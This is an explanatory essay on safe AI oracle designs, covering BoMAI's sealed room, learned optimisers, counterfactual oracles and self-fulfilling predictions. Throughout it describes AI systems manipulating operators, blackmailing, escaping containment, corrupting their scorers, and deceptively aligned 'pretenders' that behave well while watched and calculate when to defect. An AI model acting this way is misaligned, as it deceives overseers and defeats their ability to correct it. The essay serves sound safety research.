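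Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that would let no information escape. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the apparatus. They think the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

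BoMAI's operator reads every answer during the episode and then rewards it, so the agent has a direct incentive to influence the operator, unlike an oracle whose scored answers are erased. The design removes only the incentive to influence anyone else. Because the operator reads the answers, they can ask follow-up questions and reward things that no program can score, such as a good argument. But the operator has to give the reward before the door opens. A counterfactual oracle's share-price forecast can be scored a month later, when the price is known, while BoMAI's operator would have to stay in the room for the month and still couldn't look up the price.

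### How the agent acts and explores

BoMAI considers a huge set of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of episode i, it takes the most probable model, written ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾, and follows the policy that maximises the expected value, under that model, of

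r₍ᵢ,₀₎ + r₍ᵢ,₁₎ + … + r₍ᵢ,ₘ₋₁₎,

the rewards for the m steps of that episode. Later episodes don't appear in the sum.

The agent also needs to find out what happens when it acts differently. In the forum discussion of an early draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen explained why it shouldn't explore by itself: a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't some kind of cheat code. A human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, therefore chooses all the actions in exploratory episodes. The probability that an episode is exploratory is

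p = min{1, η · IG},

where IG is the information the agent expects to gain about the world and the mentor's behaviour, and η is a positive constant.

The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. A probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy that limit, for example, and would call on the mentor only about 14 times in the first million episodes. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would:

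lim inf (V^B − V^h) ≥ 0 with probability 1,

where V^B and V^h are the expected rewards per episode of BoMAI and the mentor. They expect it to do vastly better, but haven't proved this.

### A model that charges for memory

The agent has to learn that the outside world is irrelevant to its reward, but a wrong model could fit all the evidence. Suppose the operator enters 0.7 as the reward and the computer stores it. One model predicts the number the operator enters, while another predicts the number the computer's memory will hold a year later. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models have always been right. But an agent that believes the second model could try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the stored number to 1.

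Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent initially favour models that need little memory during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It can use an unlimited tape between episodes, but only ℓ cells of working memory during one. A model's prior weight, its probability before any evidence arrives, is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

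A model in which only the room matters can pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode and afterwards work out what happened there. The model of altered memory has to simulate the operator's later actions before it can output the reward, which should take more cells. If it needs 20 more and the two models are otherwise equal, its prior weight is about an eighth of the other's when β = 0.9 and about a millionth when β = 0.5.

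### The theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the quantity it treats as reward doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to influence the outside world. Their safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P[∃i₀ ∀i > i₀: ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign] = 1.

In words, a severe enough memory penalty makes it as likely as the designers want that, after some episode i₀, the agent will always plan with a benign model. The theorem and its application to a real machine need several assumptions:

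- **The truth is among the models.** Let M be the set of world-models and μ the true environment, meaning the process that actually produces the replies and rewards. The assumption is μ ∈ M. The result about matching the mentor also needs πʰ ∈ P, where πʰ is the mentor's policy and P is the set of policies the agent considers. The priors must have finite entropy, so that the initial uncertainty is finite.
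- **Accurate but dangerous models need more memory.** For small enough ε, with probability 1, every ν that is non-benign and ε-accurate after episode i satisfies Space(ν) > Space(μ), for all i. Space is the memory a model uses during an episode. A model is ε-accurate if its probability for any future event, given how the agent behaves, is within ε of the true one.
- **The equipment works.** No information leaves the room before the door opens, and nobody tampers with the computer. This is a claim about physics and engineering, so it has no counterpart in the notation.

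The proof combines three facts. The agent's chosen model eventually becomes ε-accurate. The model also eventually uses no more memory than μ, with a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks. The second assumption implies that a model meeting both conditions is benign.

Most of the difficulty is in that second assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in ten standard reinforcement learning test problems, comparing the number of variables that describe each problem with the width of the smallest neural network that had scored above the median on it. Larger problems tended to have wider networks, from 20 units for a two-variable problem to 1,600 for one with 24. But another problem with 24 variables needed only 400 units, so a problem's difficulty matters as well as its size. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. They need to compare one environment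 with a larger one that contains it, and they had found no data on that.

### Before the limit

"Asymptotically" means that the theorem describes what happens eventually. It doesn't establish when episode i₀ arrives or how small β has to be. Any finite number of dangerous episodes could come first, and one might be enough for a disaster. A drawback of reducing β is that the agent favours crude models for longer.

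Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should be safe too. The agent can quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It never sees the outside world directly, so it should learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving that world. The argument seems plausible, but it depends on the order in which the agent learns things, which the theorem does not cover.

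Christiano questioned how much the special prior contributed to a result about the limit. He argued that if a bad model makes the agent try to corrupt the memory, the model has made a wrong prediction and loses probability. This can happen only finitely many times, so an agent with an ordinary prior should also stop eventually. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on the agent trying dangerous things and learning from the results. Christiano thought this was a reasonable aim, but that the theorem established something weaker.

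### Objections from the forum

Cohen paid $365 in prizes for comments on the draft, which differed considerably from the published design. The draft penalised slow computation instead of memory use and included an antechamber that induced amnesia.

The largest prize, $120, went to Dai for identifying a problem with the world-models. The shortest program that predicts the operator accurately might be a simulation of a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve and work out how to predict our world. These beings could make accurate predictions until the agent relied on them, then make a false prediction that led it to print something harmful. Dai later raised a related worry about counterfactual oracles that conclude they are in a simulation.

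Cohen thought that simulating a civilisation would be too slow to compete with simpler ways of predicting the same thing. Christiano won $90 for showing that the draft's penalty hardly helped, because a program could calculate its predictions in advance and the penalty would not count that time. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that simulated beings would dominate the agent's predictions at perhaps one in five.

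Dai also objected to the draft's claim that the agent was "benign", since it would manipulate the operator's mind if that maximized its reward. Cohen agreed and changed "benign" to "unambitious" in the title. Dai's larger concern was that manipulation could accidentally cause harm outside the room. To win generous rewards, the agent might persuade the operator of a harmful worldview, which the operator might then spread. Cohen thought this unlikely to be catastrophic because the agent would have no reason to make the idea spread, and he proposed changing the set-up whenever an operator came out manipulated. Dai replied that repeated attempts increase the risk. If one successful manipulation in twenty were catastrophic, ten in a row would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe.

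An answer that looks honest may still be wrong, because the agent gains by convincing the operator. Dai gave the example of a patient who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the patient is also the operator, "yes" would send them out of the room and end the rewards, so the agent would say "no". Dai suggested giving a single reward for the whole episode, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room. Christiano added that people who used such a system would quickly fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers.

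Cohen's remedy was to ask for a proposal in one episode and the best case against it in the next, to make the operators better judges. Dai pointed out that the case against it would also be written to persuade, so someone would need to ask for a reply, then a reply to the reply, and so on through a rapidly growing tree of arguments.

Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Making the operator harder to manipulate, for example by adding a second person who could cancel the reward, might make breaking out of the box the easier option. Cohen answered that breaking out is useless if the box is secure, but conceded that the design is unsafe otherwise. The commenter doubted that anyone could be sure the box was secure, since a superintelligent AI might understand physics better than its designers. This is a serious weakness, because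 a leak would give the agent a way to affect its reward from outside, and therefore a reason to want power there.

Cohen and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of blackmail. The agent could threaten to harm the outside world unless it gets a high reward, and since it doesn't care what happens there, it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent any threat from being carried out by doing nothing after leaving. This reply is reassuring only if the operator's judgement is still sound when they leave.

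Cohen responded to the possibility that successive episodes might bargain with one another by saying that BoMAI considers only what its actions cause. When cousin_it asked how the agent would avoid simulating suffering people inside its world-models, Cohen had no answer and agreed that someone would have to add a safeguard.

### Why better rewards would not be enough

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain more fully why they expect an advanced agent to interfere with its own reward. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had proposed earlier, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. One hypothesis is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer, and because this is true, the evidence should come to favour it. If there is a way to take over the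 world and secure the maximum reward from then on, AIXI would find it and carry it out.

Researchers have collected many cases of AI systems that exploited badly written objectives. Cohen and colleagues argue that more careful design cannot solve this problem, because no designer can close every loophole against an agent with enough power to take over the source of its reward.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.9 per step for honest work. Taking over would require 1,000 steps without reward, after which it would earn 1 per step. It would lose 900 at first and gain an extra 0.1 per step afterwards, so it would come out ahead only after 10,000 steps in total. An episode of 100 steps would remove that incentive, but a faster takeover could still be worthwhile, and BoMAI's sealed room is meant to rule that out too.

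The argument applies to an ideal agent that maximises reward. BoMAI is also an ideal agent, and it ignores later episodes by definition; whether a trained system would do the same is a separate question. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, since it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and his co-authors hope that designers can carry its safety features over to practical systems. In the forum discussion, Cohen acknowledged that the necessary approximations might give rise to learned optimisers, which are trained models that search for ways to reach goals of their own.

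## Learned optimisers: why a safe reward need not give a safe oracle

Armstrong's proofs and the theorem about BoMAI concern systems that pursue their reward by definition. Engineers would have to train a real oracle, and training doesn't put a goal into a model directly. It adjusts the model until its answers score well, and a model can score well while pursuing some other goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analysed this problem at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in June 2019, the summer of Armstrong's contest.

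### A goal that training never sees

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score best on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through a network's possible parameters. It might find a network that only applies learned rules, or one that runs its own search, much as a chess program compares lines of play. The second kind is a learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimiser", after a Greek word for "below".

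They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them brains that care about food, company and avoiding pain. Pursuing those goals helped people reproduce for a long time, yet someone who pursues them today may decide not to have children. They offer the comparison only as an illustration and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

Designers therefore need both outer alignment, where the training objective matches what they want, and inner alignment, where the model's own goal matches the training objective. A scoring rule that rewards an oracle for ruining a bank is an outer alignment problem. Armstrong's erasures fix the scoring rule, but training could still produce a model with a different goal, which is an inner alignment problem.

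In symbols, training chooses the parameters

θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

O_base is the training objective, O_mesa is the model's own objective, and π_θ is the behaviour of a model with parameters θ. The model's own objective determines how it behaves, but training scores only the behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the agent that seeks red things would walk to the chair, navigating as skilfully as it did in training.

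Richer data may not help. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light and not from the button. But an agent that pursues light and an agent that pursues button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so training does not favour either.

### When training would favour a search

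Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show why some tasks favour learned optimisers more than others. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, N the number of different situations that each need their own behaviour, x the searching that the model does when it runs, and f(x) what training must spend to build that ability. The optimisation available for each situation is

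(P − f(x))/N + x.

If training uses 20 bits to produce each bit of search, it has 20/N fewer bits for tuning the model to each of N situations. With 10 situations, the model gains 1 bit of search but loses 2 bits of tuning in each, so fixed rules do better. With 1,000 situations, it loses only 0.02 bits in each, so search does much better.

A general-purpose oracle would face varied questions, so this argument suggests that training would favour search. Training an oracle to predict people may also favour search, because people plan, and a model that can represent planning could use the same machinery to plan for itself. The best entries in Armstrong's contest asked an oracle to predict the work of researchers, so they relied on the kind of prediction most likely to produce a learned optimiser. An oracle that only forecasts rainfall would have much less need to represent planning, and Hubinger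 and colleagues suggest narrow tasks as one way to avoid the problem.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes its work as "still only speculative" and doesn't claim that training will usually produce dangerous optimisers. It lists, among the possibilities, that learned optimisers will rarely arise in advanced systems. It also leaves open whether a model needs an internal search to pursue a goal consistently.

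### Three oracles with the same score

Three quite different models could emerge from training a counterfactual oracle on share prices:

- An accuracy-seeker minimises the true difference between its forecast and the price.
- A score-seeker minimises the error that the scoring machine records.
- A pretender pursues some result in the outside world, such as control of more computers. It forecasts well for now because training would change its goal if it didn't.

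All three give the same forecasts until one of them has a chance to cheat. The score-seeker would then alter the machine's memory, and the pretender would stop forecasting once it had a better way to pursue its goal.

The model that seeks accuracy would still gain by moving the price, even though it looks like the model the designers want. This is why Dai changed his mind about the scorer.

A participant called Ofer described how an oracle that cares only about its current loss might arrange for many copies of itself to run in unusually favourable conditions, such as with the right answer already stored inside them. It would then have a good chance of being one of those copies. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared in scored episodes, so he counted it as an inner alignment problem too. Dai eventually suggested that inner alignment could fail in so many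 ways that researchers should look for a general solution instead of blocking each failure separately.

Hubinger and colleagues call a model that pretends to be aligned "deceptively aligned". Such a model needs a goal that extends beyond its next adjustment, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of adjustment will eventually end. Their example of how a model might acquire that knowledge involves a system close to an oracle. Engineers who want it to forecast technology shares may give it data on current AI research, from which it could work out its own situation. Such data would be easy to withhold from a maze-solver, but much harder to withhold from an oracle that is supposed to answer questions on any subject.

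In the discussion under *Contest*, Hubinger applied the argument to Armstrong's design. He thought anyone hoping to train a counterfactual oracle was already in trouble, because most learned optimisers "will care about things other than just the counterfactual case". He had no data on how often this would happen. His claim rests on the idea that many goals fit the same training results, and that caring only about unread answers is one of them.

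Armstrong's company simulation can show what this would look like. Suppose engineers first train an oracle on rainfall, which nobody can influence by publishing a forecast. A model that minimises its error only after erasures will give the same answers as a model that minimises its error in every episode. People then ask about a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o after a forecast of o. The model that cares only about erasures answers 6. With a 1% erasure rate, the other model minimises

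0.01(o − 6)² + 0.99(0.4o − 4.2)²,

and answers about 10.2, close to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

The first erased forecast would miss by 4.2, and training would start to correct the model, but by then people would have read an average of 99 such forecasts.

Another participant asked whether learned optimisers would still matter if everyone knew that the oracle optimised only the specified objective. Hubinger agreed that it made sense to consider outer and inner alignment separately, but said that they constrain each other. For instance, if instilling a goal requires many scored examples, designers can't choose an objective that almost never produces a score. By May 2020 he was comparing whole safety plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), where he assessed each plan separately on outer alignment, inner alignment, and how well it could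 compete in training and in performance.

### Incentives and selection

Christiano thought much of the contest discussion relied on the wrong kind of argument. People reasoned that the best way to earn a high reward is to have some property P, so a model that tries to earn a high reward will have P. His example was the claim that a model won't manipulate anyone because manipulation doesn't help it earn the intended reward. He wanted people to show instead that training will find a model with property P.

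Armstrong's safety argument has this form, since it tells designers how a perfect reward-maximiser would behave, but not whether training will produce one.

The distinction also weakens some arguments that oracles are dangerous. An oracle might gain a great deal by ruining a bank, but training won't necessarily find a model that does so. As Christiano had pointed out to Turner, supervised gradient descent gives no credit for changing the outcome, so a model that ruins banks would have to emerge for some other reason.

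Dai asked whether this was an objection to the contest itself, since Armstrong had told entrants to assume that oracles were motivated only by the current episode. Christiano said it applied to reasoning from incentives generally, and more strongly when the incentives differ from what a plausible training method would select for. He suggested specifying the training method first. His default was to keep whichever model had made the best predictions so far on the erased questions.

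Dai objected that real training methods also use regularisers, which favour simpler models to improve generalisation, and that future methods might rely even more on such preferences. Christiano didn't think this affected his conclusions, but Dai's point seems important for the three oracles above. If their scores are equal, other features of the training method will determine which one it produces.

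Hubinger and colleagues find that these features may favour different kinds of model. A preference for short programs may favour the pretender, because it can look up parts of the training objective in its surroundings instead of storing them all. A limit on computing time may favour a model whose goal really is the training objective, because it doesn't spend time looking for chances to defect. On a difficult question, however, that search may take only a small part of the total time. A time limit might also favour models that pursue a convenient substitute for the objective, because they have less to work out. These considerations aren't enough to deduce which kind of model a particular training run would produce.

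### What random selection guarantees

Defenders of the counterfactual oracle can best reply that the scored cases are selected at random. Random selection provides the guarantee described in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, that these cases don't differ noticeably from real ones.

Random erasures are a strong reply to the worry that a pretender will behave well during training and defect afterwards. Ordinary training gives such a model many clues about whether it is still being trained. Hubinger and colleagues mention that engineers may train a system in a simulation and then use it in the real world, run it for longer than they did in training, or stop adjusting it. With random erasures, training never ends, and the question contains no sign of whether a person will read the answer, so the model can't choose to misbehave only when its answer won't be scored.

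The oracle can still misbehave when someone might be reading its answer. With a 1% erasure rate, people have a 99% chance of reading the first harmful answer and a 90% chance of reading all of the first ten. If a single answer can cause a disaster, corrections come too late. To reduce the chance of reading the first harmful answer to 1%, people would have to erase 99% of answers.

Random selection also can't guarantee that future questions will resemble those the model has trained on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor at the time. A model might behave well until its input contained the factors, which would show that much time had passed. Erased questions from that later period would contain the factors as often as the others, so training could eventually penalise the change in behaviour. But the first bad answer would again have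 a 99% chance of reaching a reader.

They also argue that a model may gamble even if it can't tell training from use. In their example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a grid, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five episodes, of which the first two are training. If it goes to B in either of those, training changes its goal to A. A robot that knows the schedule can go to A twice and then to B three times. If it can't tell the episodes apart and goes to B with probability p each time, its expected number of visits is

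1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)².

Hubinger and colleagues put the best value of p at about 0.61. Their stated rules give 5/9, or about 0.56, but the conclusion is the same. Hiding the schedule reduces the robot's expected visits from 3 to about 1.13, but the robot should still go to B more than half the time.

A pretender in an oracle would have much better odds. If one published answer could achieve its goal, an attempt has only a 1% chance of ending in an erasure. One advantage of the design is that this risk never falls, so a pretender gains nothing by waiting for training to end and might reveal itself early, while it is still too weak to do much damage. It could still gain by waiting for a better opportunity, such as a question whose answer people will follow without checking.

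### Evidence from trained models

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and presented no experiment. Later researchers have shown that a model can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct. They call this goal misgeneralisation and identify it from behaviour, without having to prove that the model contains a search. In the standard example, published by Langosco and colleagues in 2022, an agent played a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end, as competently as before.

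*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar experiment with language models. The experimenters rewarded correct answers, but the correct answer in the training set was always option A. The models learned to choose by position instead of correctness. Training also decoupled the models' reasoning from the options they chose, and their behaviour shifted on data unlike the training data.

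The reward in this experiment never favoured a wrong answer. A model that always chose A would score 100% in training, but 25% on a test with four options in random order. The oracle trained on rainfall has the same weakness, because its data fits both the intended goal and one that will later produce different answers.

Models can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward itself, and researchers have tested whether this leads to wider misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that gamed its rewards and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of such gaming. It compares each with a version that did not game its rewards. All scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although gaming caused some misaligned behaviour. The fine-tuned GPT-4o also showed more activity in an internal feature associated with a toxic persona.

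These results count against the idea that a model which learns to game a scorer will automatically become generally hostile. They are less informative about rare failures. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 answers, a 1,000-answer test would miss it about 90% of the time. The experiments also do not show how an oracle would behave if it could really reach its scorer. They do establish that correct rewards can produce the wrong goal, the part of the argument that matters most for a counterfactual oracle.

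*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduced goal misgeneralisation by selecting training situations in which the agent had high regret, meaning that its score was far below the best possible score. An agent that seeks red things would score 0 out of a possible 1 in the maze with the blue door and the red chair, so the method would select that maze for more training. Selecting situations only because the agent scores badly is less reliable, since some of them may offer little reward to any agent.

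Random erasure does almost the opposite, because it samples questions only as often as people ask them. If one question in 10,000 separates the intended goal from a substitute, a 1% erasure rate means that only one in a million of all questions asked will both separate the two goals and be scored. Engineers could add questions chosen to separate them and keep all the answers hidden. But to tell an accuracy-seeker from a score-seeker, they would have to give the model a real or convincingly simulated chance to corrupt its scorer. Hubinger and colleagues add that the work grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended goal. A goal that takes 30 bits to describe may have about a billion simpler alternatives to rule out.

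Closer supervision might catch some of these failures. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews methods that score each step of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where these methods can expose errors early. It doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer to select models partly by what happens inside them, but in 2019 they considered this out of reach. They also warned that whoever inspects a model might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

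## Predictors that ignore their own influence

Erasures protect people from manipulation by hiding some answers, but then nobody can use those answers. Several researchers looked for an oracle that doesn't need this protection because it never considers the effects of its answers. Such an oracle would have no incentive to ruin a bank or attack its scorer, even if it could. It is hard to build, and hard to distinguish from an oracle that merely hasn't had a chance to influence anything.

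### An oracle with no idea of itself

In July 2019, Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle that doesn't model itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that reads vast amounts of data, perhaps the whole internet, and learns to fill in parts that its designers have masked. This is self-supervised learning, the method behind language models such as GPT-2. To fill the gaps well, the system has to build a model of the world. Byrnes wanted that model to contain no special representation of the system itself, its outputs or their consequences.

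Suppose the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from news stories that researchers are running an AI on that computer, but it doesn't identify that AI as itself. It can't plan to influence its readers, because its world-model doesn't connect its own choices with events in the world.

It can't hold a conversation either, so ordinary software would have to search the world-model for, say, the most probable scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years. If the scenario has a scientist combining two therapies, people can try that combination.

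A second question is harder because the oracle is famous by then. If people ask how someone will cure Alzheimer's, it may predict that the scientists in Mexico will get the cure from their oracle. It would then have to predict its own answer from the outside, and it can't simulate itself perfectly without an infinite regress. Byrnes would avoid this by asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

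A predicted scenario may also omit something important. Byrnes imagined one in which "cancer is cured" because a plague kills everyone, and another in which the treatment causes the plague but the description leaves that out. He proposed asking follow-up questions about the treatment's effects on lifespan and the environment. The answers might be wrong, but he expected them not to be manipulative. The questions would help only if people thought to ask about the right effect.

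The design rules out reinforcement learning, because a system trained that way represents its own actions. The system also can't be an agent, since Byrnes thought a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself. People, rather than the system, would have to carry out any suggestions, though they could ask the oracle how to improve its own design if they described it in the third person.

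One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe, but said that nobody knew how to build one. Byrnes had offered a system modelled on the human neocortex as an example, but humans are self-aware. He had also offered Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that searches all computable explanations of its data for the simplest. He conceded that this second example was wrong, because the predictive program might have a concept of itself even if the search that finds it does not.

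Another commenter doubted that ignorance of itself would make an optimiser harmless. Byrnes argued that repeating whatever happened to work, as bacteria do, is much easier to contain than planning with foresight, and asked for an example of a disaster without such planning. The commenter imagined a program that models only computer memory and tries to fill it with zeros. By accident it finds a security flaw that gives it more memory, and then a way to make other computers send it zeros, which overloads the internet. The example needs a long run of lucky accidents, so it mostly shows that self-unawareness would not completely guarantee safety.

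### Predictions that change the next input

About two weeks later, Byrnes replaced his proposal. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* drops the requirement of self-unawareness, partly because a system may reason better if it knows how it came to believe something. Byrnes relied on four restrictions instead:

- The system only answers questions.
- People ask only what would happen in a world without advanced AI.
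- Engineers fix the training data and their order in advance, then freeze the model before anyone uses it.
- People get answers through the system's existing ability to fill gaps, not through a new interface to its world-model.

When the data is fixed in advance, a model gains nothing by trying to make the files easier to predict. Byrnes argued, much as Christiano did, that gradient descent wouldn't favour such a strategy. If the strategy appeared by chance, further training would be just as likely to remove it.

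He became less confident after considering systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, engineers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then immediately give it journal articles about that material. Suppose articles on pyrite are erratic and those on hematite are clear. The system might name hematite because the articles that follow will be easier to predict.

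A reader, interstice, answered that a consistent set of probabilities wouldn't have this fault. Suppose the system gives pyrite a 60% chance and hematite 40%. The likeliest article has a 1 in 1,000 chance of following "hematite", but on pyrite so many strange articles are possible that the likeliest has a chance of only one in a million. If the system picks the most probable combination of answer and article, it compares

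0.6 × 0.000001 with 0.4 × 0.001,

and names hematite. But all the possible pyrite articles together still have a 60% chance. A system that samples an answer from its probabilities will name pyrite 60% of the time, however hard the articles are to predict.

Byrnes accepted the logic, but expected practical systems to use shortcuts that sometimes break it, as human reasoning does. He also described how a system might, by accident, fill a gap in a text with a plea that it is trapped in a computer and will suffer unless someone feeds it zeros. The plea is a terrible guess at the missing text, but if someone complied, every later prediction would be easy. According to interstice, gradient descent would discourage the plea because it compares each guess with the actual missing text and does not reward making later text easier to predict.

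One of Byrnes's remedies was to put a marker between an answer and any material chosen because of it, and to clear the system's short-term memory there. Engineers could then test whether the text x before the marker still affects predictions of the text y after it. If the two are separate,

P(y | x, marker) = P(y | marker).

This could work for interactions the engineers know about. But a system could also infer from general knowledge about how people use AI that someone might act on its output, and Byrnes found this much harder to prevent. He later added a note to his August proposal saying he was no longer excited about this direction.

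### The parable of the forecasting machine

In October 2019, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a general forecasting machine that learns only to make its predictions more accurate. No one has given the machine a goal in the outside world, so it sounds harmless. An engineer in the story argues that it doesn't compare the effects of different answers, since it simply outputs its prediction of what it will observe.

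But if people trust the machine, share prices rise when it predicts a rise, and voters respond to its forecasts. A machine that took this influence into account would favour predictable outcomes, including terrible ones. The story's narrator thinks of Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which would be very easy to forecast.

The story then compares the machine to a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 and costs 1 cent because traders give the event a 1% chance. Someone who spends $1,000 on these contracts and then causes the event will collect $100,000. The market therefore rewards people for causing unexpected events, perhaps by assassinating someone or ruining their own company. Rewarding accuracy can thus create an incentive to make the world less predictable as well as the opposite incentive to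 make it more predictable.

Parts of a trained network resemble traders, because training gives more influence to the parts that help the network predict. Suppose the published forecast is a weighted average of the parts' forecasts, with weights updated by Bayes' rule. One part has 1% of the weight and gives an event a 90% chance, while all the others give it 1%. If the event happens, that part's weight rises to about 48%, so it would gain a lot of influence if it could make its prediction come true.

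However, a trader can act outside the market, while a part of a network can influence people only through what the network publishes. In this example, the part raises the published forecast only from 1% to 1.9%, which is unlikely to cause anything. The comparison is more worrying when the part already has a lot of influence or the event depends on a very small change.

Near the end, the narrator is a strategically thinking cluster of connections inside the machine. Training keeps the cluster because it provides useful information, but it sometimes distorts answers for its own purposes. If it removes 10 units of error and adds 1, the machine is still more accurate with it than without it. But gradient descent can adjust a cluster as well as strengthen or weaken it, so it should favour a version that removes the 10 units without adding the 1. The danger therefore depends on the distortion being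 hard to separate from the useful work. One reader thought this ending contradicted the rest of the story, because the cluster gives up accuracy to influence people.

Another reader suggested keeping many forecasting strategies and publishing the forecast of one chosen at random from the top 5% by past accuracy. If that group contained 20 strategies, one that relied on self-fulfilling forecasts would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having its forecast published.

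*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* collects cases in which people responded to such incentives. In one, an unknown pollster reported that the singer Kid Rock was leading Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Someone who knew the poll was coming could have made up to 15 cents a contract by betting against her first, although a spokesman denied that this was the poll's purpose. In 2014, a forecast of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases helped prompt the international response that kept it from coming true. These cases show that forecasts can change events and that people exploit this, but they do not show that training produces parts of a network that exploit it too.

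### Self-fulfilling predictions without self-awareness

Two days after Demski's story appeared, John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) argued that the machine would probably not make self-fulfilling predictions by default, and offered a prize for finding what could go wrong. The machine might know that a Predict-O-Matic exists without treating it as itself. Maxwell called this "dualist" and compared the machine to a neuroscientist, who gets no special knowledge of neurons from having a brain. He also pointed out that a system can't take its answer as given while it is still working that answer out.

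Hubinger disagreed about the default. If the data make a predictor build a model of itself, it will contain the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its description of that machinery. Training tends to favour simpler models, so he expected the two to merge, which would let the predictor identify which thing in the world it is. Maxwell answered that being a prediction process doesn't make a system good at recognising one. The disagreement depends on how a network stores knowledge, and neither side had experimental evidence.

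Lukas Finnveden thought the training data mattered more. If engineers trained a model on events its own predictions had influenced, finding self-fulfilling predictions would make it more accurate, so training would select for that ability. If they trained it only on events it couldn't affect and then froze it, he agreed that it probably wouldn't look for such predictions.

Demski added that a machine can arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without anyone searching for one. Suppose someone often asks the machine what he will do, and tends to do what it predicts if he can. His behaviour becomes more regular, which makes the next prediction easier to follow. If the machine learns to anticipate this, it may immediately give the prediction that this process would eventually have reached.

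Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes three ways in which this could happen to a predictor with no idea of itself.

One is a belief that another very accurate predictor exists. Suppose machine A forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. In the story, an important person consults machine B, which A believes is always right. If B's forecast turns out wrong, A finds the story implausible and changes the forecast to match the outcome. But the person would act differently on the new forecast, so the outcome changes too. A keeps revising until it finds a forecast that comes true because the person believes it. Maxwell later conceded that this wouldn't always happen, since fixing one part of the story can make another part less plausible.

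A predictor might also simulate a machine that simulates another machine, and so on, until one near the bottom runs out of computing power and crashes. The machine above it predicts a world with no forecast, and each higher machine predicts a world where people have read the forecast from the level below. For the company in Armstrong's simulation, the forecasts would climb from 6 as they would under repeated correction, reaching 10.47 ten levels up, close to the self-confirming 10.5.

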